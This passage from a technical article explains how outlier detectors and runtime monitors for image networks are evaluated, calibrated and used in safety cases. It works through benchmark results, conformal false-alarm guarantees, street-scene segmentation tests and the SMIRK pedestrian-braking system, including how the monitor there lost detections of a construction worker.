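| CIFAR-10 | far | 90.7 | 88.0 | 95.2 (bounding boxes) |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 80.3 | 79.9 | 81.3 (GEN) |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 77.8 | 79.3 | 88.7 (bounding boxes) |
| ImageNet | near | 76.0 | 74.8 | 81.4 (SCALE) |
| ImageNet | far | 85.2 | 89.5 | 96.5 (SCALE) |

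The team developed the bounding-box score, which groups similar training images within each class and records the range of many internal quantities for each group. For a new image, the simplest version counts how many quantities fall outside the ranges of the best-fitting group in the predicted class. SCALE rescales activations before the network computes its outputs, and GEN uses the softmax probabilities.

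Far outliers have become much easier to detect, but on near outliers the best score beats plain softmax by only one to five points. A score's performance can also depend heavily on the type of network. ASH, a relative of SCALE, reached 95.7% on far outliers with the convolutional network ResNet-50 but 44.6%, worse than guessing, with the transformer Swin-T. Retraining the network to detect outliers does not guarantee good results either. *RankOOD* (2025) reports that G-ODIN, a successor to ODIN that requires such training, ranked first on far outliers for CIFAR-100 but last on near ones.

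Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) built an industrial data set, *ICONIC-444*, by photographing more than three million nuts, grains, sweets, stones and other small objects as they fell through a prototype sorting machine. They trained networks on four sorting tasks and tested 22 outlier scores, including the four above.

| Score | AUROC | Missed outliers at 5% false alarms | Missed outliers at 1% false alarms |
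|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 95.5% | 14.0% | 23.5% |
| OpenMax | 91.3% | 32.0% | 71.4% |
| ODIN | 86.5% | 33.9% | 49.5% |
| Softmax | 81.1% | 62.3% | 81.5% |

Many papers call the middle column FPR95. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, FPR95 instead means the false-alarm rate when the monitor rejects 95% of outliers.

OpenMax has a higher AUROC than ODIN, but it misses far more outliers when the threshold allows 1% false alarms. Krumpl and colleagues argue for 1% rather than 5% because a plant can rarely accept throwing away one good almond in twenty. GRAM, the best score on average, checks whether combinations of activations in many layers resemble those seen in training. It still fails strangely on some outliers. With a network trained on almonds and a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms, it accepted 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts.

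The near-linear link between accuracy and outlier detection has not held up well either. In *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger applied 21 scores to 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in how they had been trained on ImageNet. Average AUROC tended to rise with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard version. Beyond that it fell slightly, as training methods designed to raise accuracy changed the activations that many scores depend on. The choice of outliers accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the particular pairing of network and score for another 21%. No score was best for every network. GRAM was among the more stable scores, but it did no better than chance at finding wrong labels on familiar images.

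### What calibration guarantees

A score of 0.06 does not by itself tell an engineer whether to reject an image. Conformal calibration, a statistical method, turns any score into a decision with a known false-alarm rate. The engineer sets aside n familiar images that played no part in training and computes their scores. For a new image,

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new score) / (n + 1).

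If 9 of 999 calibration images score at least as high as the new one, p is 10/1,000, or 0.01. A monitor that rejects every image with p ≤ 0.01 raises a false alarm on at most 1% of familiar images.

The proof assumes that the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that every order of the 1,000 images is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000. The monitor rejects the image only if its score is among the ten highest, which happens with probability 10/1,000. Ties can only make rejection rarer. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the same rule for scores that are lower for outliers. With n calibration images, the smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% limit needs at least 99 calibration images.

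The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. For a particular set of 999 independent images, the actual false-alarm rate is usually between about 0.5% and 1.7%. Bates and colleagues consider the average too weak a guarantee for a company that has only one data set. They construct more cautious p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, say 95%, but using them sometimes means detecting fewer outliers.

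P-values computed from the same calibration set also depend on one another. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new image looks more unusual than it is, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates. This dependence matters when engineers combine p-values to judge a whole batch of images, often with Fisher's test. Bates and colleagues show that when a large batch is three times the size of the calibration set, the test can raise a false alarm 20.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

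Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail on the road. Calibration images from sunny drives are not exchangeable with images from a rainy evening, so the false-alarm rate may rise well above 1% even if the network handles rain well. Successive camera images also resemble each other. In *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos applies conformal monitors to a simulated emergency braking system, combines the p-values from a short window of images, and notes that these p-values may not be independent or evenly distributed. The newer *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) still assumes that familiar test inputs are exchangeable with the calibration data.

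The proof holds for any score, even one that cannot distinguish outliers from familiar images. A random number drawn for each image would satisfy the same bound, and the monitor would then reject about 1% of all images, outliers included. Calibration would not have fixed ODIN's failure on VGG16 either. At a threshold that only 1% of familiar images exceed, every rejected noise image scores higher than 99% of the familiar ones, so if the monitor rejected a share q of the noise, the AUROC would be at least 0.99 × q. The AUROC was 5.5%, so q is at most 5.6%. The monitor would therefore have accepted at least 94% of the noise images, even with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

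### Why missed outliers have no such bound

Familiar images do not contain the information needed for a matching guarantee on missed outliers. Suppose that familiar inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that half of the inputs in operation are outliers. If the outliers lie between 2 and 3, the best monitor accepts everything up to 1 and makes no errors.

Now suppose that the outliers lie between 0.9 and 1 instead. A monitor that accepts this range misses every outlier, which is 50% of all inputs. Rejecting the range causes false alarms on a tenth of the familiar inputs, or 5% of all inputs, so rejecting it is now better. The developers see only familiar data, which look the same in both situations, so they would build the same monitor for both. That monitor is worse than the best one in at least one of the two situations, whatever it does between 0.9 and 1, and more familiar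 data would not help.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) turn this kind of argument into general theorems in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They call outlier detection learnable if some training method gets closer and closer to the lowest possible error as it trains on more familiar data, for any outliers the setting allows. They prove that no method can do this in general when familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap, and that under some conditions no method can do it even without overlap.

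How much these theorems matter in practice is debatable. Like the NP-completeness of verification, they concern the worst case, and the cigarette butts that reach a sorting machine are not chosen to defeat it. Fang and colleagues point out that the conditions for impossibility may not hold in practice, and they describe settings in which outlier detection is learnable. Anyone using one of these positive results in a safety case would have to argue that the system's real inputs meet the result's conditions.

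### Inputs far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* that the softmax score can miss even the most extreme outliers. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number leaves every ReLU on or off as before, so it multiplies the outputs by the same number. If an image gives outputs of 1.2, 1 and 0.8, multiplying every value in the image by 10 gives 12, 10 and 8, and the softmax score falls from 0.60 to 0.13. Multiplying by 50 instead lowers the score to about 0.00005.

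Biases have little effect once the input is large enough. As an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction, one class eventually gets nearly all of the softmax probability. ODIN's temperature only delays this. At T = 1,000, the outputs must be a thousand times larger to produce the same probabilities.

Pixel values have an upper limit, so a camera cannot produce an image 50 times brighter than white. The theorem therefore does not show that any real photograph will cause this failure, though VGG16's strong response to noise looks like a mild version of it. As a remedy, Hein and colleagues also proposed training the network to give low confidence on noise and on the worst variations of it that a search can find. This helps within the range of images a camera can produce, but it does not remove the effect far outside that range, because the theorem also applies to the retrained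 network.

### Density models

Density models can fail to flag outliers, even though they seem better suited to the task than classifiers, which are trained only to tell classes apart. A density model learns to assign high values to images like those in its training set, so a monitor could reject any image with a low value. However, *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) reports that models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher densities to the house numbers in SVHN than to CIFAR-10's own test images.

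An idealised example shows how this can happen. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose that in familiar images these numbers are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The log density is then a constant minus half the sum of the squared numbers. That sum is about 3,072 for a familiar image but about 768 for an outlier with half the contrast, so the outlier's log density is higher by about 1,152. An image of all zeros has the highest density, although no familiar image comes close to it. Nalisnick and colleagues trace their result to a similar cause, which is that pixel values in SVHN have roughly the same average as those in CIFAR-10 but vary less.

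One reply is to reject images with unusually high densities as well as those with unusually low ones. This works in the example because nearly every familiar image has a sum of squares between about 2,800 and 3,300. The two-sided test catches the low-contrast outliers it was designed for, but it would pass an image with a single value of 55.4 and zeros everywhere else, which has a sum of squares of about 3,072.

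### Training on sample outliers

Outlier Exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2019, makes explicit assumptions about outliers. Developers collect images that belong to none of the classes and train the network to give every class the same softmax probability on them, while also training it to label familiar images as usual. The collected images provide some of the information about outliers that the familiar images lack.

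Networks trained with sample outliers detect some other kinds of outliers much better than others. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, *AOE* (2026) reports that Outlier Exposure reaches an AUROC of 99.9% on outliers from Tiny ImageNet, 84.4% on SVHN, 80.7% on handwritten digits and 76.7% on CIFAR-10. Two variants of the method, MixOE and DOE, also scored between 75% and 79% on CIFAR-10. An average over all the test sets would hide these differences. The near-perfect result on Tiny ImageNet would make sense if the sample outliers closely resembled that dataset.

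If developers keep some sample outliers for testing, they can also bound the share of outliers that a monitor misses. By the rule of three, if the monitor rejects all of 300 independently drawn outliers, it misses at most about 1% of outliers from that source, with 95% confidence. The bound may not hold for outliers from other sources. In the sorting experiment, GRAM missed 0.00% of about 100,000 photographs from general collections such as ImageNet, even at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but this result did not reveal the problem with the wood pellets.

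## Street scenes: turning an outlier score into a safety requirement

An AUROC is enough to rank outlier scores, but a safety requirement has to limit how often the accepted outputs may be wrong. Henriksson proposes connecting outlier scores to such a requirement with a curve that plots the errors among accepted outputs against the share of outputs accepted. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to semantic segmentation networks, which assign a class such as "road", "car" or "person" to every pixel of a street scene.

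### The Mahalanobis distance

The outlier score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud of points, relative to how widely the cloud spreads in that direction. Suppose a two-dimensional cloud has mean (0, 0), a horizontal variance of 4, a vertical variance of 1 and no correlation. The distance of a point (x, y) is then √(x²/4 + y²/1). The point (2, 0) has distance 1 and the point (0, 2) has distance 2, although both are two units from the centre.

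The general formula also takes correlation into account. For a point x, a mean μ and a covariance matrix S,

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)).

If both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.8, the cloud stretches along the diagonal. The point (1, 1) lies at distance 1.05, but (1, −1) is at 3.16.

Lee and colleagues had used a class-wise version in 2018 to score whole images. Henriksson and colleagues score each pixel separately, using the 19 softmax shares that the network gives it, one per class. For each class, they collected up to a million training pixels that the network had labelled correctly and computed the mean and covariance of their shares. The score of a new pixel is its distance from the mean of the class that the network predicts for it. (The shares always add up to 1, so their covariance matrix has no exact inverse, and a program has to drop one share or use an approximation.)

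A simplified example that uses only the largest share shows why each class needs its own statistics. Suppose this share averages 97% for correctly classified "road" pixels, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and 80% for correctly classified "person" pixels, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A share of 90% is then 3.5 standard deviations below the "road" average but only one above the "person" average. A single softmax threshold would treat the two pixels alike. The distance also increases when a share is unusually high, so a "person" pixel with a share of 100% gets a worse score than one with 90%.

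### Risk and coverage

Researchers studied the rejection of uncertain outputs long before deep learning. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) traces the optimal rejection rule to a 1970 paper by Chow. Suppose a wrong label carries a penalty of 1, a rejection carries a penalty of c, and a label is correct with probability p. Accepting the label has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so rejection is better whenever p is below 1 − c. If c is 0.1, the system should reject every label that is less than 90% likely to be correct.

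Engineers rarely know either number. Softmax shares are unreliable estimates of p, and *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) notes that the costs depend on the application and on users' preferences. A risk–coverage curve shows the risk and coverage at every threshold, so engineers can decide on the costs later.

In a simple example, ten pixels are ordered by increasing distance, and the network has labelled the first, ninth and tenth wrongly. If the monitor accepts all ten, 30% of the accepted labels are wrong. If it accepts the eight nearest, the figure falls to 12.5%. If it accepts only the five nearest, the figure rises to 20%, because the stricter threshold removes three correct labels and no wrong ones. With a good score, the risk keeps falling as coverage falls.

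The method can work well for ordinary classifiers. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv reached a top-5 error of 2% on ImageNet at 60% coverage, meaning that the network's five best guesses missed the correct class for only 2% of accepted images. Segmentation also involves a choice between rejecting pixels, patches or entire images (*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, 2026). Henriksson and colleagues reject pixels, so the rest of the vehicle's software receives a scene in which some pixels have no label.

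Risk here is one minus the intersection over union (IoU). For a single class, the IoU is the number of pixels that the network correctly assigns to the class, divided by the number that the network, the human annotators or both assign to it. If the annotators label 100 pixels "person" and the network labels 90, 80 of them correctly, the IoU is 80/110, or 73%, and the risk is 27%. The reported figures are averages over the 19 classes, so a rare class counts as much as the road.

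As an example, the team assumed a safety requirement of at most 15% risk and at least 50% coverage. This requirement applies only to the network, and the team expects stricter requirements for the full perception system. Coverage counts all pixels equally, and people usually take up a small part of a street scene. A monitor could therefore reject every pixel showing a person and still keep more than half of the image.

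### Cityscapes networks on other roads

The team tested three networks that others had trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes mostly from German cities. The networks were PSPNet and two versions of DeepLab, one with MobileNet as its first stage and the other with the larger ResNet-101. The six test sets contained images from Germany, the United States and Israel. (The paper counts Switzerland as a fourth country, but lists no Swiss evaluation set.) The table shows each network's coverage at 15% risk.

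| Evaluation set | Images | Recorded in | PSPNet | DeepLab (MobileNet) | DeepLab (ResNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation | 500 | Germany | 99.19% | 98.18% | 98.67% |
| KITTI-360 training | 49,004 | Karlsruhe, Germany | 94.59% | 62.22% | 98.31% |
| KITTI-360 validation | 12,276 | Karlsruhe, Germany | 86.19% | 46.36% | 93.48% |
| A2D2 | 41,277 | South-east Germany | 0.27% | 0.01% | 42.66% |
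| BDD100K, US part | 3,281 | US coasts | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.61% |
| BDD100K, Israeli part | 362 | Israel | 0.16% | 0.01% | 0.07% |

All three networks met the requirement on Cityscapes, and none came close on BDD100K. Even the best network, the ResNet version, would have needed a permitted risk of 28.59% to keep half the pixels on BDD100K. The same network would have passed on A2D2 with a permitted risk of 15.24%, so its failure there depends on the exact permitted risk, which was assumed.

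On the larger KITTI-360 set, the ResNet version had a risk of 23.9% before any rejection, and the monitor lowered it to 15% while keeping 98.31% of the pixels. Rejecting so few pixels can lower the risk this much because the risk is an average that weights all classes equally, so removing a small number of mislabelled pixels from rare classes has a large effect. For the same reason, a risk of 15% does not mean that 15% of the accepted pixels are wrong.

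The distance was also worse at detecting errors on the image sets where the networks made more errors. The AUROC, which here measures how often a wrongly labelled pixel has a larger distance than a correctly labelled one, was 88–89% on the Cityscapes validation images. It fell to 61–73% on the US images and to 54% for the MobileNet version on the images from Israel, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

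For PSPNet, stricter thresholds raised the risk on several sets, as in the ten-pixel example. Henriksson and colleagues suggest that the network is overconfident, so the monitor removes correct pixels before wrong ones. The distance's penalty for unusually high shares may also contribute. PSPNet had the highest IoU on Cityscapes, but the ResNet version beat it on every other set, so a developer who chose by Cityscapes results would have picked the weaker network for the others.

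### Thresholds, cameras and labels

To get these results, the team tried 60 thresholds on each image, between the smallest and largest distance in that image, then averaged the risk and coverage at each step. They state that this shows the measure at its best and is infeasible in operation, where the monitor would need a threshold fixed in advance.

Adjusting the thresholds to each image also hides how unfamiliar the image is as a whole. If every pixel in a scene lies far from the training data, the thresholds move outwards and the monitor still accepts some pixels. The curves show how well the distance ranks pixels within an image, but not whether a threshold chosen in Germany would reject most of an American scene. If the per-image results are the best possible, such a threshold could keep the US risk within 15% only by rejecting more than 99% of the pixels.

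The datasets also differ in more than location. Some BDD100K cameras do not face straight ahead. KITTI-360 images are nearly four times as wide as they are high, while Cityscapes images are twice as wide. A2D2 divides some classes more finely, for example by separating cobblestones from normal road surface, and the team suspects that this lowered the networks' scores. KITTI-360 and A2D2 were both recorded in Germany, but the networks did best on KITTI-360, whose annotators followed the Cityscapes conventions, and two of the three failed almost completely on A2D2. The results therefore do not show how much of the loss in performance comes from driving in another country, and the team recommends retraining on a mixture of datasets for a fairer comparison.

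The same problem can make a detector look better than it is. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.00 for a detector that separated undamaged roads in Cityscapes from damaged roads in another dataset. The detector also raised false alarms on lane markings, so the paper attributes the result to differences in camera, location and recording conditions.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

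Henriksson and colleagues call a whole set of images in-distribution if some threshold meets the requirement. The KITTI-360 validation images are therefore in-distribution for two of the networks and out-of-distribution for the third. This definition depends on the errors a network makes, whereas the usual one depends only on where an image comes from. Under the usual definition, a network may label an outlier correctly or a familiar image wrongly.

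Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should be judged by the errors it catches. They call the inputs on which a network is correct its "model scope", and a perfect monitor would reject every input outside it. A perfect outlier detector would reject a different set of inputs. For example, one of their networks labels 93.7% of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 80.4% after the brightness is doubled. Suppose the detector receives 1,000 images of each kind and treats the brightened ones as outliers. It would reject all the brightened images, of which the network labels 196 wrongly and 804 correctly, and accept all the originals, including the 63 that the network labels wrongly.

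It is also unclear whether the brightened images should count as outliers. The boundary is clearer for new classes, because an image of a dinosaur belongs to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. But brightness, blur and noise increase gradually, so the experimenter has to choose the cut-off.

To measure how much the distinction matters, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect outlier detector on 27 combinations of familiar and unfamiliar images, each with two networks. The detector should do best when the outliers belong to new classes, since every label the network gives them is wrong, but even then it missed more than 7% of all errors in most tests. It missed a larger share when the outliers were altered images or adversarial examples, which an attacker has modified to cause an error. The team also compared six real monitors and found that the best at detecting outliers were not always the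 best at detecting errors.

These experiments used small images, so the percentages are weak evidence about street scenes, but the distinction does not depend on image size. The risk–coverage curve already meets the main demand of Guérin and colleagues, because it counts errors. Henriksson and colleagues also follow one of the Guérin team's practical recommendations by computing the class statistics only from correctly labelled pixels. When Guérin and colleagues similarly removed mislabelled training images, a monitor that checks the range of each activation caught 77% of errors on average instead of 75%, and its precision stayed at 68%.

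Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many scores do not reliably detect outliers either. A distance computed from activations shows whether an input produces unusual activations, and an uncertainty score shows whether the network is unsure which of its classes to choose. Neither directly measures whether the input comes from another source. The team trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to learn what separates a dog from a cat, and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 53.7%.

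Li and colleagues also studied networks trained on ImageNet, using a linear classifier that had access to the activations of both familiar and unfamiliar images. This classifier could not fully separate the two on difficult outliers. They call the remaining error irreducible for any method based on these activations, which is somewhat too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might do better. They also found that restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most informative directions raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average, but the best directions for one kind of outlier made detection worse for others. This second limitation is harder to avoid, because engineers would have to know the outliers in advance to choose the directions.

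Training a network to handle unusual conditions well can also make those conditions harder to detect. Developers train a driving network to give the same labels in bright and dim light, and the better they succeed, the less a change in the light shows in its outputs. Li and colleagues consider an extra class for "anything else" the most natural alternative, but it works only if the training examples resemble the outliers that occur later. They call this unrealistic in settings such as autonomous driving, where the outliers keep changing.

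### Unfamiliarity as a reason for caution

Guérin and colleagues' proposal requires labels, which a car on the road doesn't have. Its developers can count errors on their test images, but those counts don't apply to images unlike those. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) argue similarly in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that safety claims hold only within the stated operational design domain, so the system needs some way to recognise when it has left that domain. An unfamiliar image is therefore a reason for caution even when the network might be right about it.

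Suppose tests have established an error rate of at most 0.1% on familiar inputs, and 1% of inputs in operation are unfamiliar. The error rate on unfamiliar inputs is unknown, so a cautious engineer assumes that the network gets all of them wrong. Without a monitor, the system could act on a wrong output for up to about 1.1% of all inputs. With a monitor that misses a fifth of the outliers, the bound falls to 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1%, or about 0.3%. The engineer can calculate this bound without knowing how well the network handles unfamiliar inputs, but needs an upper limit on the fraction of outliers the monitor misses, which familiar data alone cannot provide.

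Hodge and colleagues also give an example of what such a monitor would not catch. A traffic-sign detector built for Europe may encounter a Chinese sign, which is outside its domain, or a rare European sign that appears in only a few training images. An outlier score might flag either one. It is much less likely to flag a sign that was in the training data but that the network failed to learn because of how developers trained it.

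*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, including Guérin, 2026) compares the two kinds of monitor on a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The outlier monitor uses only the image, checking its brightness, colour saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. The error monitor compares numbers from the network's last layer before the output with the ranges seen during correct detections. Each percentage in the table is a share of all the images in its row.

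| Test images | Network wrong | Errors caught: outlier monitor | Errors caught: error monitor | Correct outputs rejected: outlier monitor | Correct outputs rejected: error monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20.2 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 15.0 | 6.6 |
| Medium noise | 60.0 | 60.0 | 3.7 | 40.0 | 14.6 |
| Heavy fog | 29.3 | 28.1 | 8.0 | 66.6 | 9.0 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 13.4 | 10.8 |

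On unaltered images, the two monitors caught about the same number of errors, but the outlier monitor rejected more than twice as many correct outputs. With medium noise, the outlier monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected every image, while the error monitor accepted most of the wrong outputs. Dario and colleagues suggest that the error monitor is vulnerable because it depends on the network that the noise disturbs. They recommend running the outlier monitor first and using the error monitor on the images it accepts.

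This precaution fails on the frosted blur, evidently because the four image properties changed too little to trigger the outlier monitor. Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate on corrupted images because such images are rare. Ordinary images are a bigger problem. On these, the two monitors and a third, which checks the aircraft's position and attitude, together caught just under half of the errors and rejected correct outputs on 31.1% of the images. The team concludes that systems with these monitors are not yet available often enough for safety-critical use.

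Another 2026 paper on landing systems, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, uses almost the same term, "out-of-model-scope", for a different test. It proposes rejecting an output if the internal features the network relies on are absent, even when the image looks normal and the network is confident. This test could reject some familiar images that an outlier score would accept.

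Developers can also train a monitor directly on known failures. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) did this in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* for a detector that sometimes misses people in general photographs. The detector found 64.3% of the people in the test images. Filtering the images with each of three outlier scores, with thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate, raised this figure to only 65.1–65.5% among accepted images. Filtering with the monitor trained on failures raised it to 84.5%.

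Most of that advantage disappeared on unfamiliar images. Across six collections that included cartoons, paintings and bad weather, the share of people found in accepted images averaged 34.2% with the trained monitor and 32.8% with the best of the three outlier scores. In rain, snow and fog, the conditions closest to driving, the figures were 71.4% and 68.3%.

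## A pedestrian braking system: an outlier score inside a safety case

Whether rejecting an outlier makes a car safer depends on what the car does next. SMIRK, an emergency-braking system for a simulated car, does not brake after a rejection. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) present a complete safety case for its learned component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, along with the code and data. They stress that nobody should use the system in a real vehicle. They report the detector's results with and without its outlier monitor, so readers can calculate which errors the monitor removed and which it added.

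### Two hazards

SMIRK assists the driver on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at speeds of up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. It can brake but not steer.

In a workshop, the team identified two hazards. One is that SMIRK misses a pedestrian, which could be fatal, although the driver can still brake. The other is "ghost braking", in which SMIRK brakes hard for something that is not a pedestrian, such as a traffic cone. This could also be fatal, and the driver would have no chance to counteract it. SMIRK therefore does nothing when the monitor flags a detection as unfamiliar, and leaves the decision to the driver. A driverless car could not do this because, as Henriksson points out, the system itself is responsible for the fallback.

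The main safety requirement is that SMIRK brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team derived two requirements for the camera software from this one. The software must identify a pedestrian whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, and it must reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. The second requirement does not cover every false detection. A shop-window dummy at the roadside might look just like the pedestrians in the training data. Accepting it would not violate the requirement, but the car would still brake with no pedestrian there.

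### From the radar to the brakes

The radar measures the distance to an object ahead and the speed at which the gap is closing. Dividing the distance by the speed gives the time to collision. When this falls below four seconds, as it does at 60 metres with a closing speed of 15 metres a second, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to the detector, a version of the YOLOv5 network with about 7.5 million parameters. The detector draws a box around a possible pedestrian and gives it a confidence score between 0 and 1. The team set the threshold for accepting a box at 0.448 so that false detections occurred in about 0.1% of validation images.

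If the detector reports a pedestrian, the monitor checks the part of the image inside the box. A few hand-written rules then check that the detection makes physical sense, for instance that the pedestrian is not in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes with full force.

In the tests, a detection counts as correct if its box and the true box have an intersection over union of at least 50%. If the true box covers 4,000 pixels and the detector's box covers only the upper 1,800 of them, the intersection over union is 45%, and the detection counts as false even though the car should brake. The false detections therefore include both badly placed boxes around real pedestrians and boxes around other objects, and only the second kind can cause ghost braking.

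### The autoencoder score

The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then approximately reconstructs it. SMIRK's autoencoder compresses roughly 30,700 numbers to 1,024. The developers trained it on the same images as the detector, nearly all of which show pedestrians, so it should reconstruct pedestrians more accurately than other objects. The outlier score is the mean squared error between the original and the reconstruction, and the monitor rejects a detection if the score exceeds 0.004. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this limit corresponds to a typical error of about 6% of the brightness range.

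A toy autoencoder for two-pixel images shows both the idea and a weakness. In familiar images, the two pixels are nearly equal, with values between 0.4 and 0.6, so the autoencoder stores only their average and uses it for both pixels. It turns (0.50, 0.52) into (0.51, 0.51), with a mean squared error of 0.0001, and the monitor accepts the image. It turns (0.2, 0.8) into (0.5, 0.5), with an error of 0.09, and the monitor rejects it. But an autoencoder detects only departures from the patterns it has learned to compress, so the image (1, 1) has an error of zero even though it is far brighter than any familiar image.

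Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the entire camera image. The score responded well to nightfall and heavy fog, much as Henriksson had found with an earlier autoencoder on simulated highway scenes. But it hardly changed when a cone or a sphere replaced the pedestrian, because the object took up so little of the image. The team therefore gave the autoencoder only the contents of the detector's box and tried three ways of fitting them to its input. Stretching them to the average proportions of a pedestrian worked best. The final score therefore checks only the detected object, not the whole scene.

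The team chose a threshold that rejected about as many validation images as there were outliers among them. This required sample outliers, in this case cylinders. Henriksson adds that engineers have to repeat such tuning for every new version of the network.

SMIRK also applies the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so an object stays rejected whatever later images show. This is possible because the road never contains more than one object. Without the rule, the monitor could reject a cone in one image and accept it in a later one. If it accepted a cone in 5% of images, independently each time, the chance of at least one acceptance in 40 images, or four seconds, would be 87%. However, if the monitor rejects a pedestrian in the first image after the radar's warning, SMIRK cannot use later images to correct the mistake.

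At short distances, the autoencoder's outlier score could not reliably distinguish cylinders from pedestrians, which the team attributes to a shortage of close-up training images. SMIRK therefore runs the monitor only on objects at least 10 metres away. When a car approaches a stationary object at less than 2.5 metres a second (9 km/h), the time to collision drops below four seconds only within 10 metres, so the monitor never runs.

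### Results on new figures and shapes

The simulator offered eight human figures and five simple shapes. The team used two men, a woman and the cylinder for development. It used two other human figures, along with the sphere and the cone, for internal tests. It reserved a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, the cube and the pyramid for the final verification, which was carried out by engineers from a company that had not helped develop the network.

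The following table gives the results within 80 metres, except for the misses, where the requirement covers only the first 50 metres.

| Measure | Detector alone | With monitor | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections | 151,976 (96.1%) | 149,214 (94.4%) | at least 93% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 165 (0.18%) | 2,927 (3.2%) | at most 7% |
| False detections | 330 (0.21%) | 23 (0.015%) | at most 0.1% |
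| Runs of five images with two or more misses | 201 (0.13%) | 3,499 (2.3%) | at most 3% |

The detector alone failed the requirement on false detections. Adding the monitor brought false detections well within the limit, but it also raised the number of missed pedestrians within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972. (One of the paper's tables also gives 2,972 for the first 50 metres, but the other figures show that the correct number for that distance is 2,927.) Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets all its requirements.

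The last row of the table makes that conclusion doubtful. The requirement is that in 99% of runs of five images, the system misses a pedestrian no more than once. This allows two or more misses in 1% of runs, not 3%. By the stricter limit, the detector passes easily on its own but fails with the monitor.

The paper describes the 330 false detections as roughly half pyramids and half children, but the data slices it reports imply 306 shapes and 24 badly placed boxes around pedestrians. The monitor rejected all 306 shapes and only one of the misplaced boxes. The other 23 boxes were around real people, for whom braking would have been right. On this test set, the monitor therefore eliminated ghost braking, but it also rejected 2,762 correct detections, about nine for every shape.

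### The construction worker

The paper does not say which pedestrians the monitor rejected, but its tables contain enough information to calculate this.

| Figure | Correct detections, all distances | Lost to the monitor | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 67,555 | 2,546 | 3.8% |
| Child | 63,408 | 203 | 0.3% |
| Businesswoman | 67,495 | 13 | 0.02% |

The construction worker accounts for 92% of the losses, although the detector itself missed him in only 54 images. (A separate table on children implies 48 losses instead of 203, but the three figures add up to the total only with 203.)

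None of the three figures appeared in the training data, so their absence alone cannot explain the difference. His work clothes are a plausible cause, though no experiment tested this. In a sense the monitor did what an outlier detector should do, since it rejected a kind of person missing from the training images. But the team lists male road workers among the pedestrians who may appear on SMIRK's roads, so for the braking system these rejections were errors. Guérin and colleagues described this mismatch, in which a monitor rejects a correct output because the input is unfamiliar.

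The overall limit of 7% obscures the worker's poor result. All the lost detections were within 50 metres, where the test set contains about 87,000 images of pedestrians. Each pedestrian figure went through the same 616 scenarios, so about 29,000 of these images should show the worker. The monitor rejected him in 2,546 of them, or nearly 9%. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom they call the most troublesome group, but not for the worker, although they also require the component to identify pedestrians irrespective of their appearance.

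The internal tests gave no sign of this. In those tests, with the same threshold, the monitor removed all the spheres and cones and reduced the false detections within 80 metres from 444 to 13, while losing only 20 correct detections. An estimate of the monitor's false-alarm rate based on these results would have been wrong by a factor of more than a hundred for the third man.

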